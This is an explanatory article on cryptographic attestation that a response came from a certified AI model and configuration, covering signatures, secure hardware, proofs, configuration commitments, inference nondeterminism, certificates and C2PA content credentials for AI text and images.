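# Cryptographic attestation that a response came from a certified AI model and configuration

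## What has to be shown before a reader can know which model wrote a response?

Attestation of an AI response means supplying checkable evidence of which model produced it, with which settings, and in response to what input. A label gives the same kind of information without the evidence. Most of the methods, including digital signatures, secure processors and cryptographic proofs, had other uses before language models existed. Engineers are now working out how to apply them to the text that a hosted model returns.

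Suppose someone in an online group for people with high blood pressure posts a paragraph about taking two medicines together, under the line "Answer from CareLine, a certified medical assistant". Another member reads the post and has no other information about it.

Several parties are involved with that post. The provider runs the model and returns its responses. The client is the person or program that sent the question, here the member who posted the answer. The certifier, if there is one, examined a model and signed a statement about it. The member who comes across the post is a later reader, who took no part in the exchange. Even the client receives only text from a hosted model, as *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a system for proving what a language model computed, points out. The text does not show which model wrote it, whether the provider compressed the model's weights (the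 numbers it learned in training) more than advertised, or whether the server cut the answer short.

The line above the paragraph makes three claims. The origin claim is that a particular model in a particular configuration produced the text. The configuration is everything besides the weights that shapes the output, namely the numerical precision, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's question), the template that formats the conversation, the rule for sampling words, and any tools and filters. The integrity claim is that the words on the reader's screen are the words that the model produced. The certification claim is that a certifier examined this same model and configuration and vouched for them.

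Any of these can be false while the others hold. Integrity fails if the client deletes the word "not" before posting, even though a certified model wrote the original. Origin fails if the provider, or a gateway between client and provider, serves a different model from the one it names. Wang and Tian (2026) observe in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* that gateways both choose the model and write the records that explain the choice. Even if the provider runs exactly what it says it runs and the client copies the answer faithfully, the certifier may have examined last year's version with a different system prompt.

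All three claims can be true of a bad answer. Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, a draft internet standard for signed records of single AI responses, warns that a model whose identity has been verified may still produce harmful or incorrect output. Attestation shows the reader which model answered her, but not whether the two medicines are safe together. The certifier's examination may give her some grounds for confidence about that.

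### The cryptographic tools

A cryptographic hash function takes a file or text of any length and returns a short string of fixed length, called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 returns 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Computing a digest is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to find an input that matches a given digest, or two inputs that share one. A digest can therefore identify a very large file of weights, since two people who compute the same digest hold the same file. The function operates on bytes, not meaning, so an extra space or a curly quotation mark changes the digest as completely as a different drug dose would. The parties therefore have to agree on exactly which bytes count as "the response". *AEX* (Guan, 2026), a scheme for adding signatures to the interfaces through which programs call language models, puts each request and response into a standard form before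 hashing, so that harmless differences in spacing or field order don't affect the digest.

A commitment is a published value that fixes some data in advance. The simplest kind is a digest. Once a provider has published the digest of its weights, it cannot later pass off other weights as the same ones, and outsiders cannot reconstruct the weights from the digest. A digest hides short text less well, because an outsider can hash every likely question and look for a match, a risk that Tsyrulnikov raises for yes-or-no questions. Mixing a secret random value into the text before hashing removes the risk, but then only people who know the secret can check the digest.

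The signer of a digital signature makes it with a secret private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. In practice the signer usually signs a digest of the document, which is shorter and serves equally well. According to *Digital Signatures*, an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. It doesn't show that the information is true, because a signer can also sign a false statement.

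A public key is of little use to a reader who does not know whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a certain party. The signer's own key may also need a certificate, so certificates form a chain. The chain ends in a root key that the reader accepts without further proof, typically because it came with her software. For secure hardware, the root belongs to the vendor, and Tsyrulnikov gives the root authority of Amazon's Nitro system as an example. The certifier's signed statement about a medical assistant concerns a model and its configuration rather than a key, but the reader still needs a chain for the certifier's key, because otherwise anyone could pose as the certifier.

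A nonce is a fresh random value the client includes in the request. If the signed reply contains the same value, the signer must have signed it after the client chose that value, so the provider cannot be reusing an old reply. The AIR draft requires the nonce to have at least 64 bits of randomness and to come from the party checking freshness, since a value the server picks would not rule out an old reply.

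### The full statement

With these tools the label on the medical answer can be written as a statement precise enough to check. Let H be the hash function, W the weights and C a file that describes the configuration. The statement is a tuple of six items:

S = (w, c, x, y, n, t)

The claim to be shown is that a model whose weights W have digest w = H(W), running in a configuration C with digest c = H(C), returned response y to request x at time t, in an exchange that carried the nonce n.

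The origin claim then becomes an equation, y = F(W, C, x, r), in which F is the computation that the model performs and r is the randomness it uses. The equation includes r because most assistants pick each word partly by chance, so the same request can produce many different responses. A provider free to choose r could keep redrawing until it got an answer it liked. Solberg prevents this by computing r as a hash of the client's nonce, the weight commitment, the prompt and the sampling settings. The server could still refuse to answer until a nonce gave it a draw it liked. Solberg concedes this and suggests that clients watch for it by counting refusals. For integrity, the reader hashes the text she received and compares the result with H(y). For certification, she needs the certifier's signature over the pair (w, c), and both values must match those in S.

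The signed record should also include the request and the time, which a designer might be tempted to leave out. A reader can't interpret "Yes, that is safe" without knowing the question. To protect the patient, the record can carry the hash H(x) in place of the request x, but then a later reader can check the question only if the client shows it to her. She also needs the time because a certifier may withdraw its approval, and she will want to know whether the answer came before or after. She should not rely on the time too heavily, because in the AIR format it is supplied by the software that signs the record, and Tsyrulnikov notes that compromised software can enter any time.

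Current designs cover different parts of the tuple. Tsyrulnikov's record has digests of the model, the request and the response, a time and an optional nonce, but no single digest for the whole configuration; the draft leaves sampling settings to a possible later version. Solberg's statement has a weight commitment, the sampling and stopping rules, the prompt, the response and a nonce, but no time. Guan binds a request to a response but explicitly does not claim to prove which weights ran or whether the provider added a hidden prompt. "Verified" can therefore mean quite different things under different designs, and a reader has to check which items the evidence covers.

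### One changed letter

Suppose the model's entire response is "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". Its SHA-256 digest begins with d7a8fbb3. If someone changes one letter, so that "the lazy dog" becomes "tha lazy dog", the digest begins with 77125ec2, and the remaining characters are just as different from the original's. Both values come from GIGAcalculator's *SHA-256 Generator*.

The following example uses a signature small enough to check on a pocket calculator. It keeps only the first two characters of each digest, d7 and 77, which are 215 and 119 in decimal. The signature scheme is a toy version of RSA, one of three schemes that NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) approves. The provider publishes 323 and 5 as its public key and keeps 29 private.

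1. To sign the response, the provider raises 215 to the power 29, divides by 323 and keeps the remainder, 245. It sends 245 along with the response as the signature.
2. The reader raises 245 to the power 5, divides by 323 and gets a remainder of 215. This is the value that the provider signed.
3. She hashes the text in front of her. The original sentence gives 215, the two numbers agree, and the check succeeds. The altered sentence gives 119, and the check fails.

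To make the altered sentence pass, a forger needs a new signature, which must be a number whose fifth power leaves a remainder of 119 when divided by 323. With a modulus this small, the forger can try every candidate, or factor 323 into 17 and 19 and work out the private key. Neither method is feasible against real RSA keys, which use numbers hundreds of digits long. Real schemes also sign the whole digest instead of just two characters, which reduces the chance that an altered text passes by luck from about one in 256 to one in 2 to the power 256.

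In a working system, the provider would sign a digest of the whole tuple S, so a change to the request, the nonce or the configuration digest would make the check fail in the same way. The reader would learn only that the text and signature do not match, and could not tell a malicious edit from a stray space.

### Evidence for the client and evidence for everyone else

So far the reader has had the signature, but much of the evidence about a hosted model convinces only the client. When the client's browser opens an encrypted connection to the provider, it checks the provider's certificate chain, which gives the client good reason to believe that the answer came from that provider's server. The member of the blood pressure group has no such connection to inspect. A recording of the session would not help her much either, because both ends of an ordinary encrypted connection hold the same secret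 keys for authenticating the data, and the client could have used them to fabricate the recording.

Evidence is transferable if a later reader can check it herself, as she can with a signature. NIST notes that the recipient of a signed message can use the signature to show a third party that the claimed signatory made that signature. It doesn't matter who presents the signature or whether that person is honest.

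The nonce shows freshness to the party that chose it. Tsyrulnikov states that a later auditor who neither issued nor observed the nonce can't infer from it when the exchange took place, because the client and provider could have agreed on its value at any time. An auditor who needs a reliable date has to get it from another source, such as a public log whose operator countersigns each record on arrival with its own timestamp. That date shows when the record reached the log, and the model may have run earlier.

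Nearly everyone in a public audience reads the response later, so the evidence is useful to them only if it is transferable, meaning that they can check it themselves. If only the client can check it, they have to take someone's word for which model wrote the response, just as with a label. That may be enough when the client is a hospital with a reputation to lose, but then readers are trusting the hospital, and the cryptography adds nothing for them. To check transferable evidence, a reader needs the exact text, the evidence itself, and the public key or weight commitment from a source that the provider does not control.

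The reader also learns about only one response. A client can ask the same question twenty times and post the answer he prefers, with a valid signature.

### Whom the reader must trust

Three kinds of evidence can support the origin claim. One is a signature on the statement by the provider or another issuer, which requires the reader to trust that issuer's honesty. Guan accepts that if the issuer in his own scheme is malicious, the evidence proves only that this issuer signed.

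In the hardware approach, the model runs inside a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read or alter. The processor uses a key that traces back to the chip maker to sign a report on the code loaded there, and that code signs a record of each response. The reader then relies less on the provider's word but, according to Tsyrulnikov, assumes that the hardware works as specified, that the loaded code fills in its records truthfully, that the signing key belongs to that code, and that the reader or someone acting for them can check the report against the vendor's root key.

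In the proof-based approach, the provider computes a mathematical proof that the committed weights produce the response. Solberg argues that only such a proof both relies on cryptographic assumptions alone and lets anyone check the result at any later time without having the weights. This claim covers only the step from weights to response, and Solberg says the checker must also trust a registry to publish the right commitment. That trust is needed only for closed weights, because anyone can recompute the commitment from open weights.

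| Route | What the reader checks | Whom or what she must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The issuer's signature on the statement | The issuer, to sign only what happened and to guard its key |
| Secure hardware | The processor's signed report on the loaded code, and that code's signature on the record | The chip maker and its hardware; whoever examined the code |
| Proof | A proof that the committed weights yield the response | The cryptographic assumptions, the checking program and the source of the commitment |

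The certifier belongs in every row because, even when a proof ties the paragraph about blood pressure medicine to one exact set of weights, the reader still relies on the certifier's judgment that a model with those weights, in that configuration, is fit to answer the question.

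## What must a certificate name for the claim to be exact?

The certifier signs the pair (w, c), where w identifies the weights and c the configuration file. If the file omits something that affects the answers, the provider can change the omitted item without changing c, and the certificate will still appear to match. The file therefore has to specify everything that affects the answers, which is a long list. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a system for proving that individual responses came from a commercial model, puts the weights, number formats, tokenizer, templates, hidden prompts, sampling rule and stopping rule under one commitment.

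Suppose someone asked CareLine whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. Taking them together can make lisinopril less effective and harm the kidneys, so a good answer includes a warning. Any of the changes below could remove the warning, but the line above the post would still read "CareLine".

### The parts of a configuration

A provider under heavy load may switch to a smaller or older model, which has different weights and may miss the interaction. The digest w reveals the switch, as long as someone computes it from the weights the server actually loads.

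Providers also save memory by quantizing a model, or storing each weight in fewer bits. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested the open model Llama-3.1-8B in 4-bit and 16-bit form on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The 4-bit version answered 51.4% of the questions correctly, and the 16-bit version 58.9%. The two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in, so precision may not account for the whole gap. A quantized model is a different file with a different digest, so a certificate for the original does not cover it. The same is true of the integer versions that some proof systems use. Schnabl and colleagues had a secure processor quantize the model and sign a statement that the new file came from the original. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an internet draft that expired in October 2026, adds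 error figures for each layer of the model. Such a link shows which file the quantized model came from, but not that the two would score alike.

The tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units a model reads, and the chat template adds markers that separate the provider's instructions from the user's words. If a faulty template drops the marker after the system prompt, the model may run the prompt and the patient's question together and misread the question. Song's design tokenizes the markers and the user's text separately, so a user can't type something the model would take for the start of the provider's instructions. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) assumes a public tokenizer and begins its proofs from the tokens, so the certificate has to name the tokenizer separately. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs models in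 secure hardware, instead packages the weights and configuration files together and hashes them with a Merkle tree. Its software splits the package into four-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, and keeps hashing the hashes together until one value remains, so a change to any byte changes that value.

Tinfoil also mentions providers that shorten the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) when traffic is high. If the patient mentioned kidney disease at the start of a long conversation, a shorter window may leave it out.

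The system prompt has the most obvious effect. One version may require CareLine to mention every interaction that affects the kidneys, while another may limit its answers to fewer than twenty words.

The sampling rule includes the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a less probable word. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable word. At a higher temperature, it might include a warning in only nine out of ten answers to the same question. The stopping rule also matters, since a limit of a hundred tokens may cut off an answer just before a qualification.

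Many models write hidden reasoning before they reply, and the reasoning budget limits its length. Song lists reducing this budget among the common ways providers save money at the client's expense. A certificate can fix the limit, but it can't make the model use all of it, and Song accepts that a model may end its own reasoning early under the committed prompt.

Tools and retrieved text are harder to specify in advance. If CareLine looks up interactions in a drug database, the certificate can include a digest of the database as it stood on a given day. The results of a live web search can't be hashed until they arrive, so the retrieved text, which may influence the answer, has to go into the record of each response.

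A filter is a separate program, usually a small classifier, that checks requests or replies and can block them. In its developer guide, Anthropic distinguishes these blocks from refusals by the model itself. Both reach the developer's program labeled "refusal", and a second field shows which classifier was responsible. If CareLine declines to discuss ibuprofen, a reader may want to know whether the certified model declined or an uncertified filter intervened first.

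A filter can also change which model answers. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and some requests they flag as higher-risk cybersecurity work may fall back to the older Opus 4.8. The classifiers also read stored memory, files and web results, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch. Anthropic may likewise pass a blocked Claude Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 query to an Opus model. It intends the fallback to be visible, and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, records which model served each reply. Still, two people can send requests to "Claude Fable 5" and get answers from different weights, and a certificate for the Fable weights does not cover the Opus answers.

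A certifier of such a product can either list every model that may answer, along with the routing rule, or require each record to identify the model that answered. *KNOX* (2026), a design for keeping AI agents within set rules, takes the second approach. It records a hash of the weights, the input and the output for every model in the chain, including those that plan the work and judge the result.

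### Why a fixed configuration may not give a fixed output

Even if the provider changes nothing, the same question at temperature zero can produce different answers because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. For example, if a processor keeps three significant digits and adds 1000 + 4 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it gets 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 at each step. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, and their sum rounds to 1010.

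*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a graphics processor comes to use both orders. A server groups users' requests into batches. When a batch holds a single request, the processor splits each sum into parts to keep all its cores busy, but when the batch is larger, it gives each core a whole sum to add in sequence. The rounding in one person's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. The difference is usually tiny, but it can decide between two words that are almost equally probable, and every later word builds on that choice.

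In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the server used routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

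These routines are slower because the processor can no longer choose the fastest order for each batch. In the same post, 1,000 short replies from a smaller model took 26 seconds on an ordinary server and 55 seconds on a deterministic one, or 42 after He improved one routine. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% in SGLang, a widely used serving program. Zhao and colleagues found a much larger loss on big models. A workload of 300 requests that normally took 37 seconds took 124, and in the worst case the server lost 74% of its throughput. Their method pads every batch to a fixed size and recovers much of that loss, but it works poorly when few requests are running.

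Making one user's answer repeatable may also slow down answers for users who didn't ask for repeatability. In *LLM-42* (2026), when one request that needed determinism was batched with ten that did not, the throughput of the whole batch fell by 56%.

A deterministic mode doesn't always produce deterministic results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared the raw scores a model assigns to possible next tokens while varying the batch size, how prompts were split and the reuse of earlier computation. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores matched every time in three of the four production settings tested. On Gemma3-4B, all four settings produced mismatches under every kind of variation. The researchers' own engine, for which they provide a formal proof, produced matching scores in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

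Qin and colleagues include in a fixed configuration every aspect of the platform that affects the numerical results. Zhao and colleagues limit their guarantee to one kind of hardware, one software version and one number format. A certificate that guarantees repeatable answers therefore also has to name the processor and the serving software. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that if the model samples at random, the record also needs the decoding settings and the state of the random number generator when the reply began.

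A certifier can avoid this overhead by not promising repeatable answers. A signature on a response remains valid even if the model would later word the answer differently. But the results of the certifier's own tests will then vary from run to run. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on hosted models in which supposedly deterministic runs gave task scores up to 70% apart. A certificate should therefore state how many times the certifier ran each test and how widely the scores varied.

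### Publishing the system prompt or committing to it

If CareLine's provider publishes its system prompt, any reader can see whether the prompt tells the model to recommend the owner's products. Providers often prefer to keep their prompts secret, because competitors could copy a published prompt and users could study it for ways around the rules. A provider can instead show the prompt to the certifier and publish only a commitment to it.

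The reader then learns that the prompt in use is the one the certifier saw, but not what it says, so she has to rely on the certifier to have read it and objected to anything improper. If no certifier saw the prompt, she learns only that it has not changed since the provider published the commitment. Tinfoil describes the same limit for private weights. Users can verify that they get the same model every time, but not which model it is.

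A plain digest of a short prompt, such as "You are CareLine, a medical assistant. Be brief.", is open to the same guessing as the digest of a short question. The provider therefore picks a random value s, called a salt, and publishes

k = H(s ‖ p)

where p is the prompt and ‖ means joining the two together. With a salt of 256 bits, an outsider who guesses the prompt correctly still can't confirm the guess without also finding s among 2 to the power 256 possibilities. The provider gives s and p to the certifier in private, and the certifier recomputes k. The provider still can't swap the prompt afterwards.

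Long prompts need a salt as well, because an outsider with a leaked older version may have only one line left to guess. The configuration file C should also contain k in place of the prompt, since otherwise anyone who knows the rest of the file can test guesses against c. But if the provider reissues the file with a fresh salt, k changes even if the prompt is the same, and only the certifier can tell readers whether the wording changed.

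Many system prompts also contain details that vary, such as the date or the patient's name. The certifier can approve a template for these prompts, and the record of each response can hold the values that filled it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies this to a public agency that uses a model to score grant applications. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of hashes for the model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, and places the list in a public log so it can't later rewrite what counted as the approved configuration.

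### What the certifier signs

A certificate for CareLine might contain the following.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Subject | The weights digest w and the configuration digest c |
| Tests | Digests of the test code and the questions; the scores and the number of runs |
| Scope | English-language questions about medicines for adults |
| Dates | Issued 1 September, expires 1 December |
| Revocation | Where to find the certifier's signed list of withdrawn certificates |
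| Signature | The certifier's signature over all of the above |

If a certificate has no fields describing the tests, a reader can't tell whether "certified" means the model was tested on a thousand dosing questions or only in a short demonstration. Sharif's draft defines signed records for training data, weights, quantization, deployment and single responses, but none has a field for the system prompt or test results. A reader could verify every signature and still not know what instructions the model had or how well it performed.

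The expiry date applies to the time of the response. A response given before the certificate expired still came from a certified system, even if someone reads it afterwards, but the reader needs a trustworthy date for it, which the record alone may not provide. The effect of revocation on earlier responses depends on the reason. If a thief has copied the key that signs responses, the thief can produce backdated ones, so a reader should distrust every signature under that key unless an independent log shows that the signature existed before the theft. If the certifier has found that the model gives dangerous doses, the old signatures still correctly identify the model, but people who relied on its earlier answers need to hear about the finding. A revocation notice should therefore state the reason as well as the date.

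Sharif's rules for keys suit a client who checks the answer at once. The keys that sign responses last for days or weeks, and the provider should replace them at least monthly. An old key stays on the provider's public list for a recommended 30 days and then moves to an archive. Someone who finds the blood pressure post three months later will not see the key on the list. The provider also removes compromised keys from the list, so she has to check separate revocation notices to learn whether the key was compromised or just retired, and then ask the provider for the archived key. Whoever posts an answer for later readers could spare them this by storing the key and its certificate with the answer. She also needs to know which certifiers to accept. Signed content credentials address this problem with published trust lists.

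### After a weekly update

If the provider updates the weights every week, w changes each time and the old certificate stops matching, as it should, because the certifier tested a different model. But if testing takes three weeks, the newest version will never have a certificate, because the provider will have released three more versions by the time the results arrive.

The provider could keep a certified version in service for medical questions and use the weekly versions for other purposes. Or the certifier could run automatic tests on each new version and issue certificates that last only a week. That is quicker, but a provider that knows the tests can train its model to pass them, and an update can introduce a fault that the old questions don't cover. Testing each version with new, secret questions would reduce both risks.

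Small corrections cause the same trouble, because even fixing a typo in the system prompt changes c. If the configuration file lists a separate digest for each part, the certifier can at least see which part changed and retest accordingly.

Without digests, outsiders have to infer from the model's behaviour whether it has been updated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, describes techniques that may detect significant changes to weights by querying a model from outside. It adds that researchers don't yet know the limits of these techniques well.

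### Tying a test result to a digest

So far, the reader has had to trust the certifier about the scores. Some schemes also provide evidence that the tests ran on the weights in question.

In the scheme of Schnabl and colleagues, the provider loads its model into a trusted execution environment, and the auditor loads the test code and questions into the same environment. Neither side sees the other's material. The environment runs the tests and signs a statement that links the result to digests of the model, code and questions. The statement goes into a public log. When a user later sends a question, another environment checks that its loaded model has the digest in the log and stops if it does not. The user receives the reply with a signed record that links it to the model, the question and the test result. The prototype ran on ordinary processors and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about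 48 times as much as an unprotected graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times.

South and colleagues replace the hardware with zkSNARKs, short proofs that show a computation gave a stated result while keeping chosen inputs secret. The provider proves each test answer and includes the weights digest in the proof, so anyone can check that a single set of weights produced all the results. A user who later doubts an answer can challenge the provider to prove that the same weights can produce it. Each successful challenge verifies only one answer, but random challenges make regular cheating risky. The method was far too slow for large models, since one proof for a language model with about 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds.

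Companies have begun to try the hardware version on commercial models. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on safety questions from MLCommons, a consortium that builds benchmarks. The questions had not been given to any model before, and the trial hid them from Google while hiding the weights from the evaluators. It still required some trust in Google, because part of Google's code was proprietary and outsiders could not inspect it, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the hardware had loaded. Many of the team also worked for Google. The trial was designed for secrecy, and its procedure ends when the evaluators have their result and the environment shuts down. It has no step for the public to check whether a later answer came from the tested weights.

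### Identity and quality

Attestation can support a low score in the same way as a high one. For example, the enclave run by Schnabl and colleagues supports the claim that a particular 4-bit model got nearly half of its MMLU questions wrong. South and colleagues write that such evidence is "only as useful as the evaluation itself".

A genuine score can also mislead. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found one leading developer tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the best result. An attestation for the winning version would have been accurate but would have omitted the other 26. They also cite evidence that the training data of about half of 31 models included benchmark questions. Attestation establishes which questions the certifier asked, but not whether they were in the model's training data.

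The number of questions matters too. Suppose a certifier asks CareLine 500 questions about drug interactions, drawn at random from those that patients ask, and finds no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is q, the chance of that result is (1 − q)⁵⁰⁰, which falls below 5% only when q exceeds about 0.6%. The result is therefore compatible with about six dangerous answers per thousand, and the reader of the post can't determine from a signature whether the answer she sees is one of them.

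A certifier has to test honesty separately, by asking CareLine questions it can't answer and checking whether it admits that it doesn't know. Readers can then use the digests to connect the results to the system that wrote the post.

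## What does a signed content credential prove about an AI output?

A reader needs a signed record that accompanies a post to connect it to a certifier's results. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes an open format for such records and calls the signed data a content credential. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the format to two earlier projects, one by Adobe and one by the BBC and Microsoft. In its first years, the format was used mainly for photographs, video and sound. C2PA extended it to plain text with version 2.3 in January 2026.

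### The parts of a credential

Suppose the member of the blood pressure group asks CareLine for a chart of when to take each medicine, and CareLine draws one as a PNG image. The provider's software then attaches a credential in four steps, which follow the structure in C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*.

1. The software writes assertions, which are statements about the image. One records that an AI system created it at 14:30 on 15 March. Another, the hard binding, holds a digest of the image's bytes.
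2. It writes a claim, a short document that lists the assertions with a digest of each.
3. It signs the claim with a private key, which produces the claim signature.
4. It packs the assertions, the claim and the signature into a manifest and stores the manifest inside the PNG file.

If someone changes a number on the chart, the image no longer matches the digest in the hard binding. The forger can replace that digest, but then the hard binding no longer matches the claim. If the forger updates the claim as well, the signature fails.

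A digest of the whole file can't be stored inside that file, because adding it would change the file. The hard binding therefore has an exclusion range, a stretch of bytes that the digest skips. Signers may exclude other bytes too, such as a photo's location data, so that someone can remove them later. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) used such an exclusion to change the location recorded in a signed photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro. The program they used to check the credential did not detect the change and displayed the false location.

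When another member of the group opens CareLine's chart in a validator, the validator finds the most recent manifest and checks the claim signature. It then checks any time stamp and any information about revoked certificates, then the assertions, and finally whether the image matches the hard binding. The validation chapter of C2PA (2026), version 2.3 of the specification, presents the checks in this order.

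### An edit adds a second manifest

Before posting the chart, the first member might use a photo editor to move one tablet from morning to evening. The edit changes the file's bytes, so the original hard binding no longer matches. An editor that supports credentials keeps the first manifest and adds a second.

C2PA's white paper *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes what the second manifest contains. Its first listed action, c2pa.opened, refers to an ingredient, here the original chart. The ingredient assertion gives the location and digest of the first manifest. Another action, c2pa.edited, records the change and can be labeled humanEdits. The editing software computes a new hard binding for the altered chart and signs the new claim, normally with a key belonging to the company that makes the software.

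The reader can still check the provider's signature on the first manifest, but not its hard binding, because the file no longer contains the original image. She therefore relies on the editor's software for the link between the two versions. The c2pa.edited action also doesn't show her that the change affected the dose schedule. An optional field can mark the altered rectangle of an image or the altered paragraphs of a document, and one of the white paper's examples marks paragraphs three to five of a PDF as AI-written. Software that can't locate its edits precisely may leave the field out.

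### Fields that describe the AI system

Two assertions in the white paper concern AI. The actions assertion records how the file was created and what happened to it afterwards. For a newly generated image, it must include an action named c2pa.created, with the time, the name of the software and a source type. The source type trainedAlgorithmicMedia means a model made the whole image. Other values cover existing material that a model altered, and composites with at least one AI-generated part.

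The c2pa.ai-disclosure assertion describes the model. Its only mandatory field is the model type, and the white paper's sample values, such as "diffusion", would fit many models. The model's name, a unique identifier and the degree of human oversight are optional. Google's (2026) schema, written to match version 2.4, lists three values for human oversight: fully autonomous, prompt-guided and human-validated.

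Neither assertion has a dedicated field for a digest of the weights or the system prompt, although a provider could add both. The identifier may be a web address or a package name, either of which could include the weights digest w. The actions assertion also accepts custom fields. The white paper shows how to record a user's prompt, and settings such as the random seed, as ingredients that served as input to the model. A provider could record a system prompt, or its salted commitment k, the same way. C2PA also has an assertion for hashing collections of files, which can provide a digest of the training data.

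The table compares a credential with the six items of the statement S.

| Item | Where a credential can hold it | Required for a new AI image? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights digest w | Model identifier or a custom field | No |
| Configuration digest c | Custom field; prompts and settings can also go in as ingredients | No |
| Request x | Ingredient containing the prompt | No |
| Response y | Hard binding | Yes |
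| Time t | Created action; separate time stamp | Yes for the action, no for the time stamp |
| Nonce n | Custom field | No |

The format doesn't ensure that any of these values are true except the hard binding, which the validator recomputes. If CareLine's provider runs a cheap model and enters the name of a better one, every check still passes. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes a similar case for images, in which a cryptographically valid manifest attributes an AI-generated picture to a human.

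*Signing Right Away* (2025), a design for signing photographs inside a camera's secure hardware, compares an ordinary manifest to a self-asserted log file. Its manifests can also include a hardware report attesting that certified firmware did the signing. A provider could similarly include a remote attestation of its language model in a manifest. In slides for a meeting at the web standards body W3C, C2PA (2024) asked implementers for comments on a draft extension for attestations.

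### Manifests for text

CareLine's answer about the two medicines was a paragraph of text, which has no obvious place to store a manifest. C2PA's implementation guidance gives text as an example of a format that does not support embedding and suggests keeping the manifest in an outside repository. Version 2.4 of the specification, published in April 2026, provides three ways to attach a manifest to text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes and implements all three. Encypher sells related services and says it wrote C2PA's text specification.

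For plain text, the software turns the manifest into invisible characters and appends them to the text. It uses Unicode's variation selectors, which normally follow a visible character and choose between versions of it, such as a black heart and a colored one. There are 256 selectors, one for each value a byte can take, so a manifest of 5,000 bytes becomes 5,000 invisible characters. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, 16 of the selectors take three bytes each and the other 240 take four. If the byte values are evenly spread, the manifest grows to nearly 20,000 bytes, attached to a reply that might need only 500.

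The reader sees only the reply, while the validator looks for a fixed opening sequence and decodes what follows. A text with two such blocks fails validation, which can happen when someone pastes two signed replies into a single post. According to a document published by Unicode, the body that maintains the character standard, C2PA uses valid characters in a way that violates the standard's requirements for variation selectors.

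Program code, Markdown and other structured text can hold the manifest, or a web address for it, in a block with a marker at each end. The block goes in a comment or in the header at the top of the file, where programs that use the file will ignore it. The documentation of *c2pa-structured-text 0.1.1*, a software package for this method, lists comment styles for languages from Python to SQL.

A web page can include the manifest in a script element in its HTML header, or link to it with a link element there. Encypher prefers the link, but a reader can then check the manifest only if the server hosting it is working.

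Correcting a comma in a signed text breaks the hard binding. Manifests are also easy to remove. Many platforms remove them on upload, and C2PA states that the design offers no protection against removal. A missing credential is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text.

### Who signs, and who vouches for the signer

Since the validator can't test the assertions about the model, a credential is only as reliable as its signer. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature comes from the vendor whose software or hardware produced the claim. On the edited chart, the first manifest would name the provider and the second would name the maker of the editing software. Neither would name the member who changed the schedule, unless he used the working group's extension to add his identity.

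C2PA publishes a trust list of certificate authorities so that validators can reject a certificate that someone has issued to themselves in CareLine's name. A signature made with such a certificate can still pass the integrity check, so Encypher's validator reports integrity and trust separately.

The signer's name also matters because an attacker can replace a manifest with one that makes different assertions, a re-signing attack that *Authenticated Contradictions* describes. If the attacker's software has an accepted certificate, the new credential is valid too. The reader's only clue may be that a photo-editing program, not CareLine's provider, signed the chart.

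Companies get certificates under the trust list by putting their products through C2PA's conformance program. Golaszewski and colleagues examined an early version of the program and found that it certified products without technical review. Companies largely reported their own compliance, and nobody examined the source code. C2PA (2025) notes that its specifications do not define how companies implement them. The program also doesn't test models, so "conforming" means only that an image generator's maker says it produces manifests correctly.

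### Nikon's revoked certificates

In August 2025 Nikon added credentials to its Z6 III camera, presenting them as a way to protect people and businesses from falsified images. Within about a week, the photographer Adam Horshack had bypassed them. According to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he copied a raw file from a camera without a signing function onto the Z6 III's memory card. He then used the Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode to combine that file with a neutral frame, such as a black one, and the camera signed the result as its own photograph.

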